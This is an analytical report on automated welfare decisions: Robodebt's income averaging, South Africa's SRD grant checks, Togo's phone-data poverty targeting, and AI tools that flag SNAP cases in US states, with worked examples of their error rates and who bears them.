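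Suppose a student receives an allowance of A$560 a fortnight from July to December and correctly reports that she has no earnings. She finishes her course, starts work in January and earns A$2,000 a fortnight until the tax year ends in June. Under a simplified version of Australia's income test, the allowance falls by 60 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
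|---|---|---|
| What she really earned | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Allowance she received | A$560 | none |
| What averaging assumes she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Allowance she should have had, on that assumption | A$20 | none |
| False debt | A$540 | none |

Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would lose 60 per cent of A$900, or A$540, from each payment. Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$7,020, nearly all of the A$7,280 she received and was entitled to.

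If she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, averaging would have given the right answer. The method therefore works for people with steady jobs, who seldom need benefits, but fails for people who move in and out of work. Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert who wrote a report for the later public inquiry, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to have uneven incomes because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. He had warned about the method in 2017, and told ANU Reporter in *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

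The government could see that the student had earned A$26,000 in a year when she also drew an allowance. It could reasonably have asked her when she earned the money, and a letter from her employer would have settled the question.

### Four years of warnings

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The debts averaged roughly A$4,000 per person.

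The flaw was public knowledge for most of that time. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, records heavy criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging in individual appeals, but the department kept using it for everyone else. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

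The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that could summon witnesses, began in August 2022 and reported in July 2023. Those who gave evidence included mothers of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The commission concluded that the method, as the department used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. In the report's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote that she had expected to find out how such a "patently unreliable" method became government policy, and was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

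In June 2026 a court approved a further Robodebt settlement, the largest in any Australian class action, and the scheme's total cost to the government passed A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is far more than the A$1.73 billion the government tried to collect. The new compensation covers about 125,000 people, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

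Some of the money is still in dispute because the company that financed the lawsuit appealed in August over its own payout (Caulfield 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). In September parliament passed a law exempting the compensation from tax and from the income tests for benefits. Without the exemption, the compensation might have reduced the benefits of victims who still relied on them.

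### South Africa: refusals by database and bank balance

In May 2020, early in the pandemic, South Africa created the Social Relief of Distress grant for adults aged 18 to 59 who had no means of support. It first paid R350 a month and now pays R370 (about $23), less than half the official food poverty line of R855. Around 8 million people receive it. The payment agency, SASSA, has vetted applicants automatically from the start.

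Every month, the system looks for each applicant's name in government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, because people listed there may have another source of money. It also checks with the banks how much money came into the applicant's account that month. Applicants who received more than R624 don't qualify. From April 2022, if the two checks disagreed, the bank check decided the outcome.

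The databases were often out of date, so someone who had left a job could still appear to have one. The bank check counted all deposits as income. Suppose an unemployed woman's brother sends her R700 to buy medicine for their mother. The deposit puts her over the limit, so SASSA refuses her that month's grant, although she kept none of the money. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley gives loans as another example of deposits wrongly counted as income. Despite the title, these checks apply fixed rules and don't need AI.

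SASSA had known about the bank problem since 2020. It tried a bank check that August and declined about 1.9 million people who had been receiving the grant. The government suspended the check in September because the check couldn't distinguish income from gifts. The Auditor-General's *Second special report on the financial management of government's covid-19 initiatives* reports that only six of the country's 24 banks had taken part, so the result depended partly on where a person banked. The check later became a permanent part of the system.

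### How many refusals were wrong

The earliest evidence comes from the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) itself, which was refusing close to half of the applications it processed in early June 2020. More than 70 per cent of those refused were in the unemployment-insurance database. When SASSA got an updated copy, it found that 85 per cent of these people qualified after all. So roughly 30 of every 100 applicants had been wrongly refused because the database was out of date (50 × 0.7 × 0.85).

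The Auditor-General found that by the end of August SASSA had refused 2.95 million people and reversed 920,000 of those refusals, or 31 per cent. The auditors also found 67,770 people who had received the grant without being entitled to it. They reported this as 0.32 per cent of approvals, but their total for approvals counted each person again for every month. The 67,770 were about 1.1 per cent of the 6 million people approved for August.

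Both counts are incomplete, because SASSA reconsidered a refusal only if the applicant queried it and the auditors couldn't check every database for other income. But among known cases, wrongful refusals outnumbered wrongful payments by about 14 to 1. SASSA had judged that paying the wrong people was the greater risk and decided to exclude anyone flagged "until they can prove they are entitled to the grant".

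The later evidence is weaker. A 2021 report by university researchers and a team from the Treasury estimated that the system was wrongly rejecting 35 per cent of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. They inferred this from the age of the data and how often people change jobs, without checking individual cases. On appeal, the claimants put the error rate of the database checks at 33 per cent (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*).

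Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million in April 2022. The drop doesn't measure wrongful refusals, because the government had also lowered the income limit and made everyone apply online.

### The High Court's ruling

Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, took the South African government to court in 2023. In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled that much of the system was unconstitutional. He struck down the database and bank checks and the rule that people could apply only online. He also held that "income" meant regular money from work, business or investments, not one-off gifts or loans.

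The parties had agreed in court that the databases were unreliable, and Twala found it absurd that the state expected poor applicants to correct its records. He accepted that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud. But the government had budgeted for 10.5 million people while estimating that 18.3 million qualified, and Twala concluded that it was using the checks to keep people off the grant and save money.

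That conclusion about motive is less secure than the findings about errors, which hold whatever the motive was. The budget gap is consistent with it, and the claimants said the social development department had openly admitted it, but the government denied it. The department could also have adopted bad checks in haste and then kept them because they were cheap.

Twala did not set a new amount for the grant because he regarded that as a matter for the government. He ordered ministers to produce a plan within four months for raising both the grant and the income limit. The government appealed, so none of this has taken effect.

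### The government's case and the appeal

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to Damons (2026), in *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, the government's lawyers said that any sensible system checks who is entitled to public money, that no system handling millions of applications is perfect, and that "some compromises have to be made". The system held records on about 15 million people, and the lawyers warned that replacing it with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis".

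Scale is a serious concern. If officials spent ten minutes a month on each of 15 million people, they would need 2.5 million hours a month, or more than 15,000 full-time staff. But the state could let the computer approve people and have officials review only the refusals that applicants dispute. At ten minutes each, a million disputes a month would need about 1,000 staff.

The checks also have real fraud to prevent. GroundUp's *SASSA recovers R150-million in ineligible grants payments* reports that SASSA has recovered about R150 million from people who were not eligible, and that two university students discovered that criminals had used other people's identity numbers to claim. The R150 million is less than half of one per cent of a year's spending on the grant, though the agency will not have recovered all the money it wrongly paid. An online form may also make identity fraud easier, because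 the fraudster never has to meet an official.

The Treasury's main argument to the appeal court was that the changes the campaigners wanted would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, while the country spends about R250 billion on all its grants. Most of the cost would come from raising the grant and the income limit. Correcting wrongful refusals would cost far less, since paying another million people R370 a month comes to R4.4 billion a year.

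In the High Court the government had also said that ignoring gifts and loans could add as much as R60 billion to costs, enough to pay 13.5 million more people R370 a month for a year. By the government's own count, about 10 million eligible people were missing out, so the figure makes sense only if the narrower definition of income would make several million others eligible. The Treasury may have feared this, but Twala called the range of costs highly speculative.

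The appeal judges pressed the government hardest on the online-only rule. One asked why SASSA's offices couldn't help people too poor to buy a phone. The government pointed to kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes. The court reserved judgment and had not delivered it by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government has extended the grant to March 2028 and postponed its plan for a permanent replacement until the court rules.

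The checks continue and may be spreading. IEJ's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), a statement by the campaigners, alleges that the Treasury has used budget conditions to make SASSA apply similar checks to grants for children, disabled people and pensioners.

### Who had to prove what

In each of these systems, a mismatch was a reason to ask the claimant for an explanation, but the governments treated it as proof and left the claimant to show that they were wrong. This is a *reversal of the burden of proof*, because an authority that accuses someone of fraud or demands repayment normally has to show that it is right.

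It is reasonable to ask claimants for evidence, since they usually know their own circumstances best, but many people don't respond to an official letter, even a mistaken one. A government that takes silence as agreement will therefore never discover most of its errors. In Michigan, about 5,000 of the fraud cases were settled on appeal, while nearly 63,000 were never appealed. When the agency finally checked those 63,000, it reversed about 70 per cent of them.

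The proof can also be very hard to get. During its review, the Michigan agency cancelled findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and it complained that employers often wouldn't cooperate. A former worker has far less power over an employer than a state agency does. Australians who wanted to dispute a Robodebt for 2010–11 had to find payslips from a job they might have left five or more years earlier.

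From 2021, refused applicants in South Africa could appeal, but only on the information in their original application. Someone whom the database wrongly listed as employed could not submit a letter from their former employer. The claimants told the High Court that 99 per cent of appeals failed, but that is little evidence that the refusals were right if the appeal tribunal saw only the same faulty records. The government conceded in court that this procedure was too narrow.

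Reversing the burden of proof did so much damage partly because each government applied one faulty rule to everyone. In Australia, averaging people's income produced false debts across the country and hit people with irregular work hardest, just as fingerprint checks in ration shops systematically fail people with worn fingerprints. Individual appeals did little to stop this, because the department didn't have to change its method when a tribunal cancelled one person's debt.

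When many cases share the same error, it is at least easier to correct them together. SASSA replaced one out-of-date list in June 2020, and most of the people refused because of it qualified without having to appeal. Michigan could identify the findings based on averaged wages and cancel them as a group. Australia could have done the same after the first few tribunal decisions, but it kept sending the letters until late 2019.

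## Togo: choosing recipients by phone records and machine learning

Michigan, Australia and South Africa relied too heavily on their databases, but Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, hardly had a database when the pandemic began. In late 2020 it chose the recipients of emergency aid in its poorest rural areas with *machine learning*, software that works out a rule from examples instead of following one that officials have written. The rule estimated each person's poverty from their phone use. It missed about half of the poorest phone users, but the other methods Togo could have used that autumn would have missed more.

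### Cash aid without a list of the poor

More than half of Togo's people live below the international poverty line. When lockdowns stopped many of them from working in the spring of 2020, the government had no register of who was poor. The 2011 census had not asked about wealth, and later surveys had reached only a small fraction of households. But Togo had a voter roll from late 2019, which listed each voter's home area and occupation.

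The aid programme, Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewe language), began in April 2020 around the capital, Lomé. Applicants dialled in from any mobile phone and entered their voter number. If the voter roll listed them in an informal job, such as hairdresser or taxi driver, they got $20 to $22.50 a month through mobile money, a phone-based account. About 510,000 people received payments without meeting an official.

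The government then worked with the charity GiveDirectly to reach the rural poor. It decided to pay the poorest people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the smallest administrative areas, and had enough money for 29 per cent of those who registered. It first planned for 60,000 recipients. About 140,000 eventually got the money, according to *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, a set of lecture slides by Blumenstock, Aiken and colleagues.

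### From call records to a poverty score

The method comes from Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. To find the poorest cantons, they used a public map that estimates the wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square from satellite images. Its makers trained the software on surveys from neighbouring countries. The map's estimates correlated only moderately with a survey of Togolese households (0.57, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

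This step mattered because a destitute family in the 101st canton got nothing. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) reports that such models do worse in areas missing from their training data, as Togo was. In the same study, an index of possessions picked out only 17 of the 25 areas that a consumption measure selected as poorest.

To find the poorest people within the cantons, the researchers first needed consumption estimates for a sample of residents. In September 2020 interviewers phoned people who seemed, from their call records, to live in the eligible areas, and 8,915 completed a 40-minute survey. The survey was too short to add up everything a household consumes, so the team estimated each person's consumption with a proxy means test, the kind of formula behind Indonesia's food vouchers. The formula used twelve facts about the household and was fitted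 to an earlier face-to-face survey.

Togo's two phone companies supplied records of calls, texts, data use and mobile-money payments. The records showed who contacted whom, when, for how long and through which phone mast, but not what they said. The researchers turned each person's records into roughly a thousand numbers, called *features*, such as how many masts their calls went through and how much mobile money they kept.

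The software then used a technique called *gradient boosting* to find combinations of features that predicted the consumption estimates. It built many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by those before it. One tree might separate people who use mobile data from those who don't, then split each group by how often they call at night.

The fitted model could estimate consumption for everyone on the network, including the millions of people nobody had interviewed. When someone registered for Novissi, the government looked up the estimate for their SIM card. It paid people with the lowest estimates, up to the 29 per cent it could afford.

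Much of the score reflected where people made their calls. Location features alone gave a correlation of 0.35 with the survey estimates, and all the features together gave 0.41. The model was therefore partly a finer-grained way of choosing people by region.

The survey respondents had agreed to let the researchers use their phone records, but the model scored every subscriber. Aiken and colleagues replaced the phone numbers with codes but warn that people can often be re-identified from such records.

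### How many poor people the model missed

The researchers fitted the model on part of the survey sample and checked its choices on the rest. They treated the poorest 29 per cent as the people who should have been paid. The next table shows the share of these people whom each method would have missed. The first column covers the 100 cantons, and the second covers a simulated national programme based on the earlier face-to-face survey.

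| Way of choosing | 100 poorest cantons | Whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61 | 55 |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67 | 52 |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78 | 76 |
| Farm workers first | 59 | 48 |
| Drawing lots | 70 | 71 |
| Ten questions asked of every household | no data | 40 |
| Twelve-fact formula applied to every household | no data | 37 |

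Suppose there are 290 payments for 1,000 phone users in the eligible cantons, and they should go to the poorest 290. Under the phone model, 136 of them get a payment, and the other 154 payments go to people who are better off. Choosing by prefecture reaches 113 of the 290, and drawing lots reaches about 87. So a poor person had a slightly less than even chance of being paid under the model, but a better chance than under any rule the government was considering.

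According to the paper's summary, the model cut exclusion errors by 4 to 21 per cent compared with choosing recipients by region. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, applies that range to the rural programme, but the 4 per cent comes from the national simulation. In the rural cantons the cut was 13 to 21 per cent. These are relative reductions, so the fall in the error rate from 61 to 53 per cent counts as 13 per cent.

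A household survey would have done better than the phone model. In the national simulation, the twelve-fact formula missed 37 per cent of the poor, but this assumes that the government had just visited every household and fitted the formula to fresh data, which Togo could not do in the middle of a pandemic. The fair comparison for its 2020 decision is with choosing by region or occupation, and the phone model did better than both in the cantons where Togo used it.

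The phone model compared less well with simple rules nationally. Paying farm workers first, which requires knowing only a person's occupation, missed 48 per cent of the poor, slightly fewer than the phone model. That rule would probably work only once, since people could describe themselves as farmers the next time. The Lomé rule did worse than choosing people at random, but the government had designed it to help people who lost work in the lockdown, not the poorest.

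The survey in the 100 cantons did not measure consumption, so the 53 per cent only measures how often the phone model disagreed with the formula about who was poor. The formula explains less than half of the variation in consumption, and a version fitted only to rural households explained just 17 per cent. The phone model probably missed more than 53 per cent of truly poor people, since every method did worse when the researchers limited the national simulation to rural households.

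### People the model never scored

These error rates cover only people who use phones. In rural Togo in 2018–19, 71 per cent of men and 33 per cent of women had a phone. Households that gave the surveyors a phone number consumed $2.56 per person a day, against $1.75 for those that didn't, so the people left out were poorer on average. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not systematically rank women as richer than they were, but their test excluded women who had no phone.

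Several people could register through one phone if each had a SIM card and a voter number. This helped less than it might have, because someone who bought a SIM card to apply had no call history and therefore no score.

Others dropped out during the process. The table estimates how many of every 100 poor people on the voter roll in the eligible cantons remained at each step, assuming poor voters behaved like everyone else.

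| | People left |
|---|---|
| On the voter roll | 100 |
| Tried to register | 40 |
| Completed registration, after four attempts on average | 29 |
| Had used the SIM card recently enough to get a score | 21 |
| Selected by the model | 13 |

The last step uses the model's better result among people who registered, 61 per cent of whom it identified correctly. The calculation is rough and starts from the voter roll, which may have left out more than a tenth of adults. Registration also continued after these counts, reaching nearly 486,000 SIM cards by August 2021, according to *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021).

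Even so, most of the losses came before the model selected anyone. A perfect model would have raised the last figure from 13 to 21 at most. Spending more on radio announcements, or on helpers to register people in villages, might have reached more of the poor than improving the model.

Researchers can also decide how to treat people without phones. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), a study of an Afghan aid programme, ranked households without phones first. Novissi couldn't have done this without another way to pay them.

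### A direct comparison in Bangladesh

Togo's evaluation did not include community choice, the method used in the Indonesian village meetings. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared all three approaches in Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh. The researchers measured the consumption of 5,006 households in person, held ranking meetings in 180 neighbourhoods and got statistics on phone use from all four mobile operators. Here the operators calculated the statistics themselves, so the researchers never saw the raw call records.

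The programme aimed to reach the poorest 21 per cent of households.

| Way of choosing | Poor households missed |
|---|---|
| Household survey and formula | 48 per cent |
| Ten-question survey | 58 |
| Phone model | 68 |
| Community meeting | 74 |
| Drawing lots | 79 |

The phone model was more accurate than the meetings, but its accuracy was closer to the lottery's than to the household survey's. GiveDirectly, which ran the cash programme, writes in its summary of the pilot that phone-based selection "matched survey-based methods". The study contradicts this, and further down the same page GiveDirectly itself says the household survey was more accurate.

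The results differ from Togo's partly because the Bangladesh test was harder. It had to pick out the poorest 21 per cent rather than the poorest 29, and it counted households without phones as missed. The people of Cox's Bazar are also more alike than those of a whole country, which makes the poorest harder to identify. Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a study of four countries, *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*. Their predictions of household possessions had a correlation of 0.59 with actual possessions across the whole of Togo, but 0.32 to 0.37 within the rural areas of Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, and only 0.20 in one rural Afghan province.

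They also found that phone records predict long-term poverty much better than they predict hunger. The correlation with food security was never above 0.17, which is a serious drawback for emergency aid. Household surveys have a similar weakness. Researchers on the World Bank's data blog explain that a family's roof and schooling barely change when its income collapses, so a formula based on them predicts no change in poverty. A more sophisticated algorithm doesn't help if the data contain no sign of the collapse. Phone use may change faster, but the four-country study couldn't test this because it had only one survey from each country.

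### When the less accurate method does more good

Money spent on finding the poor reduces what a government can give them. Household visits typically cost about $4 each, though the Bangladesh team did them for $1.25. The phone model's training survey cost about $46,600, and each extra household then cost almost nothing.

If a government has $10 for every household it must check, visits at $4 each would use 40 per cent of the budget, and a rougher method that leaves more money for payments could easily do more good. With $200 per household, the visits would take only 2 per cent, and accuracy would matter more.

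Aiken and colleagues estimated the budget below which the phone model does more good than household surveys. In Bangladesh the limit was $4 to $15 per household checked, depending on the cost of a visit. In Togo, where the model was more accurate, it was $31 to $51. They examined the aid budgets of 95 countries and concluded that 66 should use household surveys and 10 should use phones. For the other 19, the better method depends on whether their costs and accuracy are closer to those in Bangladesh or Togo.

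The Togo estimates are biased towards phones because they leave out households that the researchers couldn't match to a phone record. With Novissi's budget, the phone model achieved 68 per cent of the benefit of perfect selection and the household survey 66 per cent, but that lead might disappear if the missing households were counted. The cost estimates have the opposite bias, because they exclude the time people spend answering surveys.

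### Scores that go out of date

Togo's model was up to date when the rural payments began, because the survey had ended just before. When Aiken and colleagues used data about 18 months old, the share of poor people reached fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, which would remove most of the model's 8-point lead over choosing recipients by prefecture. About a fifth of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019, so they could not have had a score from the old records.

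Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert (2024), in *Time Is (Not) Money*, followed 505 phone users in Haiti between 2018 and 2021. Predictions from a model fitted to the first survey had a correlation of 0.44 with people's wealth at the time, but 0.37 with their wealth at the second survey. The researchers attribute the drop partly to changes in people's relative wealth and to the spread of apps such as WhatsApp, whose calls don't appear in the phone company's records.

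The results give little reason to expect that refitting the model on new data, the usual remedy, would work. A model fitted to the second survey predicted wealth at that time even less well, with a correlation of 0.32. The sample is small, so the difference between 0.32 and 0.37 may be due to chance. Still, phone records may have become less informative, which retraining can't fix.

Household surveys also go out of date. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) used ten years of data from four African countries and found that an up-to-date formula had an error rate of 42.4 per cent, which rose by 1.7 points for every year without an update. Governments typically update their data every five to eight years, by which time the error rate would be about 51 to 56 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with Togo's because the countries differ, but an old household register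 may be no better than a fresh phone model. A government choosing between them should test the phone model against its current register, including the out-of-date entries.

### Changing phone use to qualify

People who know that their phone use decides whether they get money have a reason to change it. This probably had little effect on Novissi's rural payments, because the model used calls from March to September 2020, before registration opened in November. A permanent programme would be more vulnerable to such changes, especially if it used a simple rule such as paying whoever spends least on calls.

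Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested how people change their phone use when money depends on it. In Kenya, 1,557 people installed an app that recorded their phone use. Some, for example, were offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app classed them as high earners. People found it easier to change the texts and calls they sent than those they received. They also found it easier to change the average length of their calls than how much the length varied.

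When the researchers explained the rule to participants, the accuracy of ordinary models fell by 23 per cent on average. A model designed to give less weight to behaviour that is easy to fake lost only about 8 per cent of its accuracy. Governments could therefore publish how such a score works without making it useless, if the Kenyan result holds for larger sums such as a few months of Novissi payments, which were worth far more than 1,000 shillings.

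Surveys are open to the same problem. Björkegren and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16 per cent in a later survey.

Secrecy protects a score from this kind of gaming, but it leaves rejected applicants with nothing to check. Someone turned down by a formula can point out that she doesn't own a motorbike, but she can't easily dispute a score built from a thousand features of her phone records. In Bangladesh, households that had seen both methods were 35 percentage points more likely to call the community meeting fair than the phone model, even though the meetings gave out about $9 and the phone model about $300. The comparison is loose, because the meetings were more recent and the researchers had told people almost nothing about how the phone model worked.

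## United States, Britain and Albania: AI that checks claims and tenders

Togo used a model to choose who got paid. Most of the AI in government offices in late 2026 has a smaller formal role, answering officials' questions or flagging cases for them to recheck. In June, Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reported that US states were increasingly using AI and that advocates saw little evidence of safeguards.

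| System | What it does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan's MiCARA | Reads SNAP cases before payment and flags possible errors | State eligibility staff |
| Nevada's risk scores | Rank SNAP cases by how likely and how large an error is | State staff |
| Anthropic and Code for America's pilot | Answers caseworkers' questions about SNAP rules | The caseworker |
| Britain's Universal Credit models | Pick out claims for review | Department staff |
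| Albania's Diella | Began as a government chatbot, then became a "minister" against corrupt public purchasing | Unclear |

A person makes the decision in the first four systems. That protects claimants less than it seems to, because an official will often respond to a flag by asking the family for more documents, and many people in Indiana lost their benefits at that stage.

### Why American states are buying

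The motive in the United States is mostly financial. The federal government has always paid for SNAP benefits in full, and in fiscal 2025 they came to $95.8 billion. President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act, passed in July 2025, makes states pay part of the cost from October 2027. Each state's share depends on its *payment error rate*, the value of its overpayments and underpayments as a percentage of all the benefits it pays. A state with a rate below 6 per cent owes nothing. At 6 per cent it owes 5 per cent of its benefits, rising to 10 per cent at a rate of 8 per cent and 15 per cent at a rate of 10 per cent. States with rates above 13.33 per cent get a delay of up to two years.

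The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put the national SNAP payment error rate at 10.62 per cent for fiscal 2025, or $10.1 billion. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, calculate that 35 states would owe money based on those figures. Michigan's rate was 9.89 per cent, and it could face a bill of $300 million, according to McClallen (2026), in *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*. A rate 0.11 points higher would have increased the bill by half. Nevada's rate has been well below the national average, but SAS, which supplies its software, says the 6 per cent threshold exposed the state to a $52 million charge, far more than a $1 million software bill.

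The payment error rate counts overpayments and underpayments, whether or not they involve fraud. Most errors are unintentional, and some hurt the recipient. Overpayments made up 9.28 points of the 2025 rate and underpayments 1.33 points, according to CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*. The next table shows how the rules would treat a family entitled to $300 a month.

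| What the state does | Error counted |
|---|---|
| Pays $400 | $100 |
| Pays $200 | $100 |
| Pays $350 | None (the rules ignore errors of up to $58) |
| Wrongly refuses the family, or cuts it off by mistake | None |

### Refusals that don't count

Critics have concluded that states can lower their SNAP payment error rates by refusing people. *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026), which models the errors using public audit data, points out that states pay no penalty for improperly denying eligible households. That is true of the payment error rate, but refusing a household doesn't always lower the rate. Corinth (2026) works through the formula in *Paying for Payment Errors*. Refusing a household removes its errors from the numerator and its benefits from the denominator, so the rate falls only if that household's errors, as a share of its benefit, are above the state's average.

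Suppose a state pays 1,000 households $300 a month each in benefits, and all of them are eligible for some amount. Of these, 800 have fixed incomes, as pensioners do, and the state makes errors in 5 per cent of the money it pays them. The other 200 have incomes that vary, as a waiter's does when shifts change every week, and the error rate for them is 30 per cent.

| | Payment error rate | State's monthly bill |
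|---|---|---|
| Everyone enrolled | 10.0 per cent | $45,000 |
| State refuses 100 pensioners | 10.6 per cent | $40,500 |
| State refuses 100 waiters | 7.8 per cent | $13,500 |

Refusing the pensioners makes the rate worse, and the bill falls only because the state feeds fewer people. Refusing the waiters cuts the bill by 70 per cent. A state gains most from losing households with irregular incomes, which were also the main victims of income averaging in Michigan and Australia.

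The state could get a similar result honestly by assessing the waiters more accurately. Halving the errors in their cases would bring the rate down to 7 per cent with everybody still enrolled. This is the best argument for AI in SNAP. A tool that reads payslips carefully could make it easier to keep the hard cases enrolled, but it could also make it easier to find them and ask them for more paperwork, and either can lower the payment error rate.

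Corinth also looked for signs that states were already responding to the incentive by cutting the number of households on SNAP. That number fell by 9.9 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. It fell by an average of 10.3 per cent in states with the strongest reason to cut their error rates, and by 7.0 and 7.2 per cent in the two groups with weaker reasons. Without Arizona, which lost half its caseload, the first figure drops to 9.0. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

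So there is no good evidence yet that the formula is driving people off SNAP. But the study compares states with each other, so it would miss a response common to all of them. The same law also widened work requirements, which could account for much of the fall.

### The other error rate

The federal government measures wrongful refusals in a separate audit, which does not affect what states will pay. Auditors look at a sample of cases that states denied, suspended or ended, and count those with a fault. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) gives a national rate of 43.81 per cent for fiscal 2024. Michigan's rate was 49.83 per cent, West Virginia's 40.93 and Nevada's 30.40. State rates ranged from 7 per cent in South Dakota to 82 per cent in Georgia.

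These numbers are alarming, but the audit covers only refusals, not everybody who is eligible, and it counts procedural faults too. A state that correctly turned down a family with too high an income but sent a defective notice would be counted as making an error. The audit therefore can't show that in 14 states more than half of eligible applicants and participants had wrongly lost or been refused benefits, as FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, writes.

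The audit also misses some people who are wrongly refused. FRAC explains that if an applicant can't reach a caseworker for the compulsory interview, the state can record a failure to complete the interview, and the auditors will treat the refusal as proper. Under that rule, many of the people whose calls went unanswered in Indiana wouldn't have counted as wrongly refused.

The government paid bonuses to states that did well on measures including this one until Congress abolished the bonuses in the 2018 farm bill. CBPP's *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System* notes that the payment error rate is now the only measure of SNAP performance that carries financial penalties. A state that buys software to improve its performance is therefore likely to focus it on payment errors.

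### What the flags have found

The Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA) reads a case before the state approves it, using AI and fixed rules to flag possible errors or inconsistencies. States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reported that the AI that reads cases runs on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications, and that separate software copies figures from documents such as payslips. The department says that eligibility staff make every decision.

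David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March that the tool had done 17,500 reviews in three months. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that these reviews found $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 per review. But Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) links the $150,000 to about 1,500 of the reviews, or $100 each. The second account is probably right because it follows Knezek's testimony more closely. Some of the payments flagged as potential errors will have been correct.

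Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA wrongly flags a case. Suppose that 1,500 of 10,000 applications contain a mistake, and that the tool catches 70 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. It would then flag 1,900 applications, 850 of them wrongly.

| | Applications | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a real mistake | 1,500 | 1,050 |
| Without one | 8,500 | 850 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,900 |

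Nearly half of the flags are false, even though the tool is right about nine in ten of the sound applications. If caseworkers write to all 1,900 flagged families and one in ten doesn't reply in time, 85 families with sound applications lose their food money. The payment error rate would not include them, and the state could still report catching 1,050 mistakes. A good caseworker would dismiss many of the false flags without writing to anybody, but the state hasn't published how often this happens either.

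Michigan officials have also been inconsistent about what a flag means. Knezek first said the tool could target the cases most likely to add to the error rate, then those "most likely for fraud". Confusing error with fraud did a lot of harm in the state's unemployment system. In July the ACLU of Michigan, a civil-liberties group, asked the department for evidence that the tool works, including on complicated applications and those from people who speak English as a second language.

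Nevada has spent about $1 million on SAS's system, which scores the state's benefit decisions every month by the likelihood of an error and the money at stake. SAS says the scores helped caseworkers find $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months. The state says nobody has been wrongly denied benefits or had them delayed as a result. This is more reassuring than Michigan's silence, but a state learns about wrongful denials mainly from complaints, and most people who lose a benefit don't complain. The published result also covers only overpayments, so it doesn't show whether the tool has helped anybody who was getting too little.

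West Virginia is paying nearly $900,000 for the same software and expects to have it fully running by early 2027. Florida has approved $4 million for machine learning, over the objections of seven members of Congress who called the technology relatively unproven. Choosing risky cases for a second look is an older idea, and the USDA's Food and Nutrition Service has studied earlier tools for it in Rhode Island, Utah, Virginia and Wisconsin. But the scale has changed, since Michigan's staff could check only a small number of cases by hand and the state now hopes to scan all of them.

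### Measuring whether the tools work

The official error rate won't show whether the software has worked. Auditors estimate it from a small sample, and Bauer and Schanzenbach put the typical standard error at 1.1 percentage points. The year-to-year change is noisier, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. If a tool cut a state's true rate by a full point, the measured rate would still rise about one time in four. If the tool had no effect, the measured rate would fall by a point or more just as often, so states will announce successes and failures that are largely due to chance.

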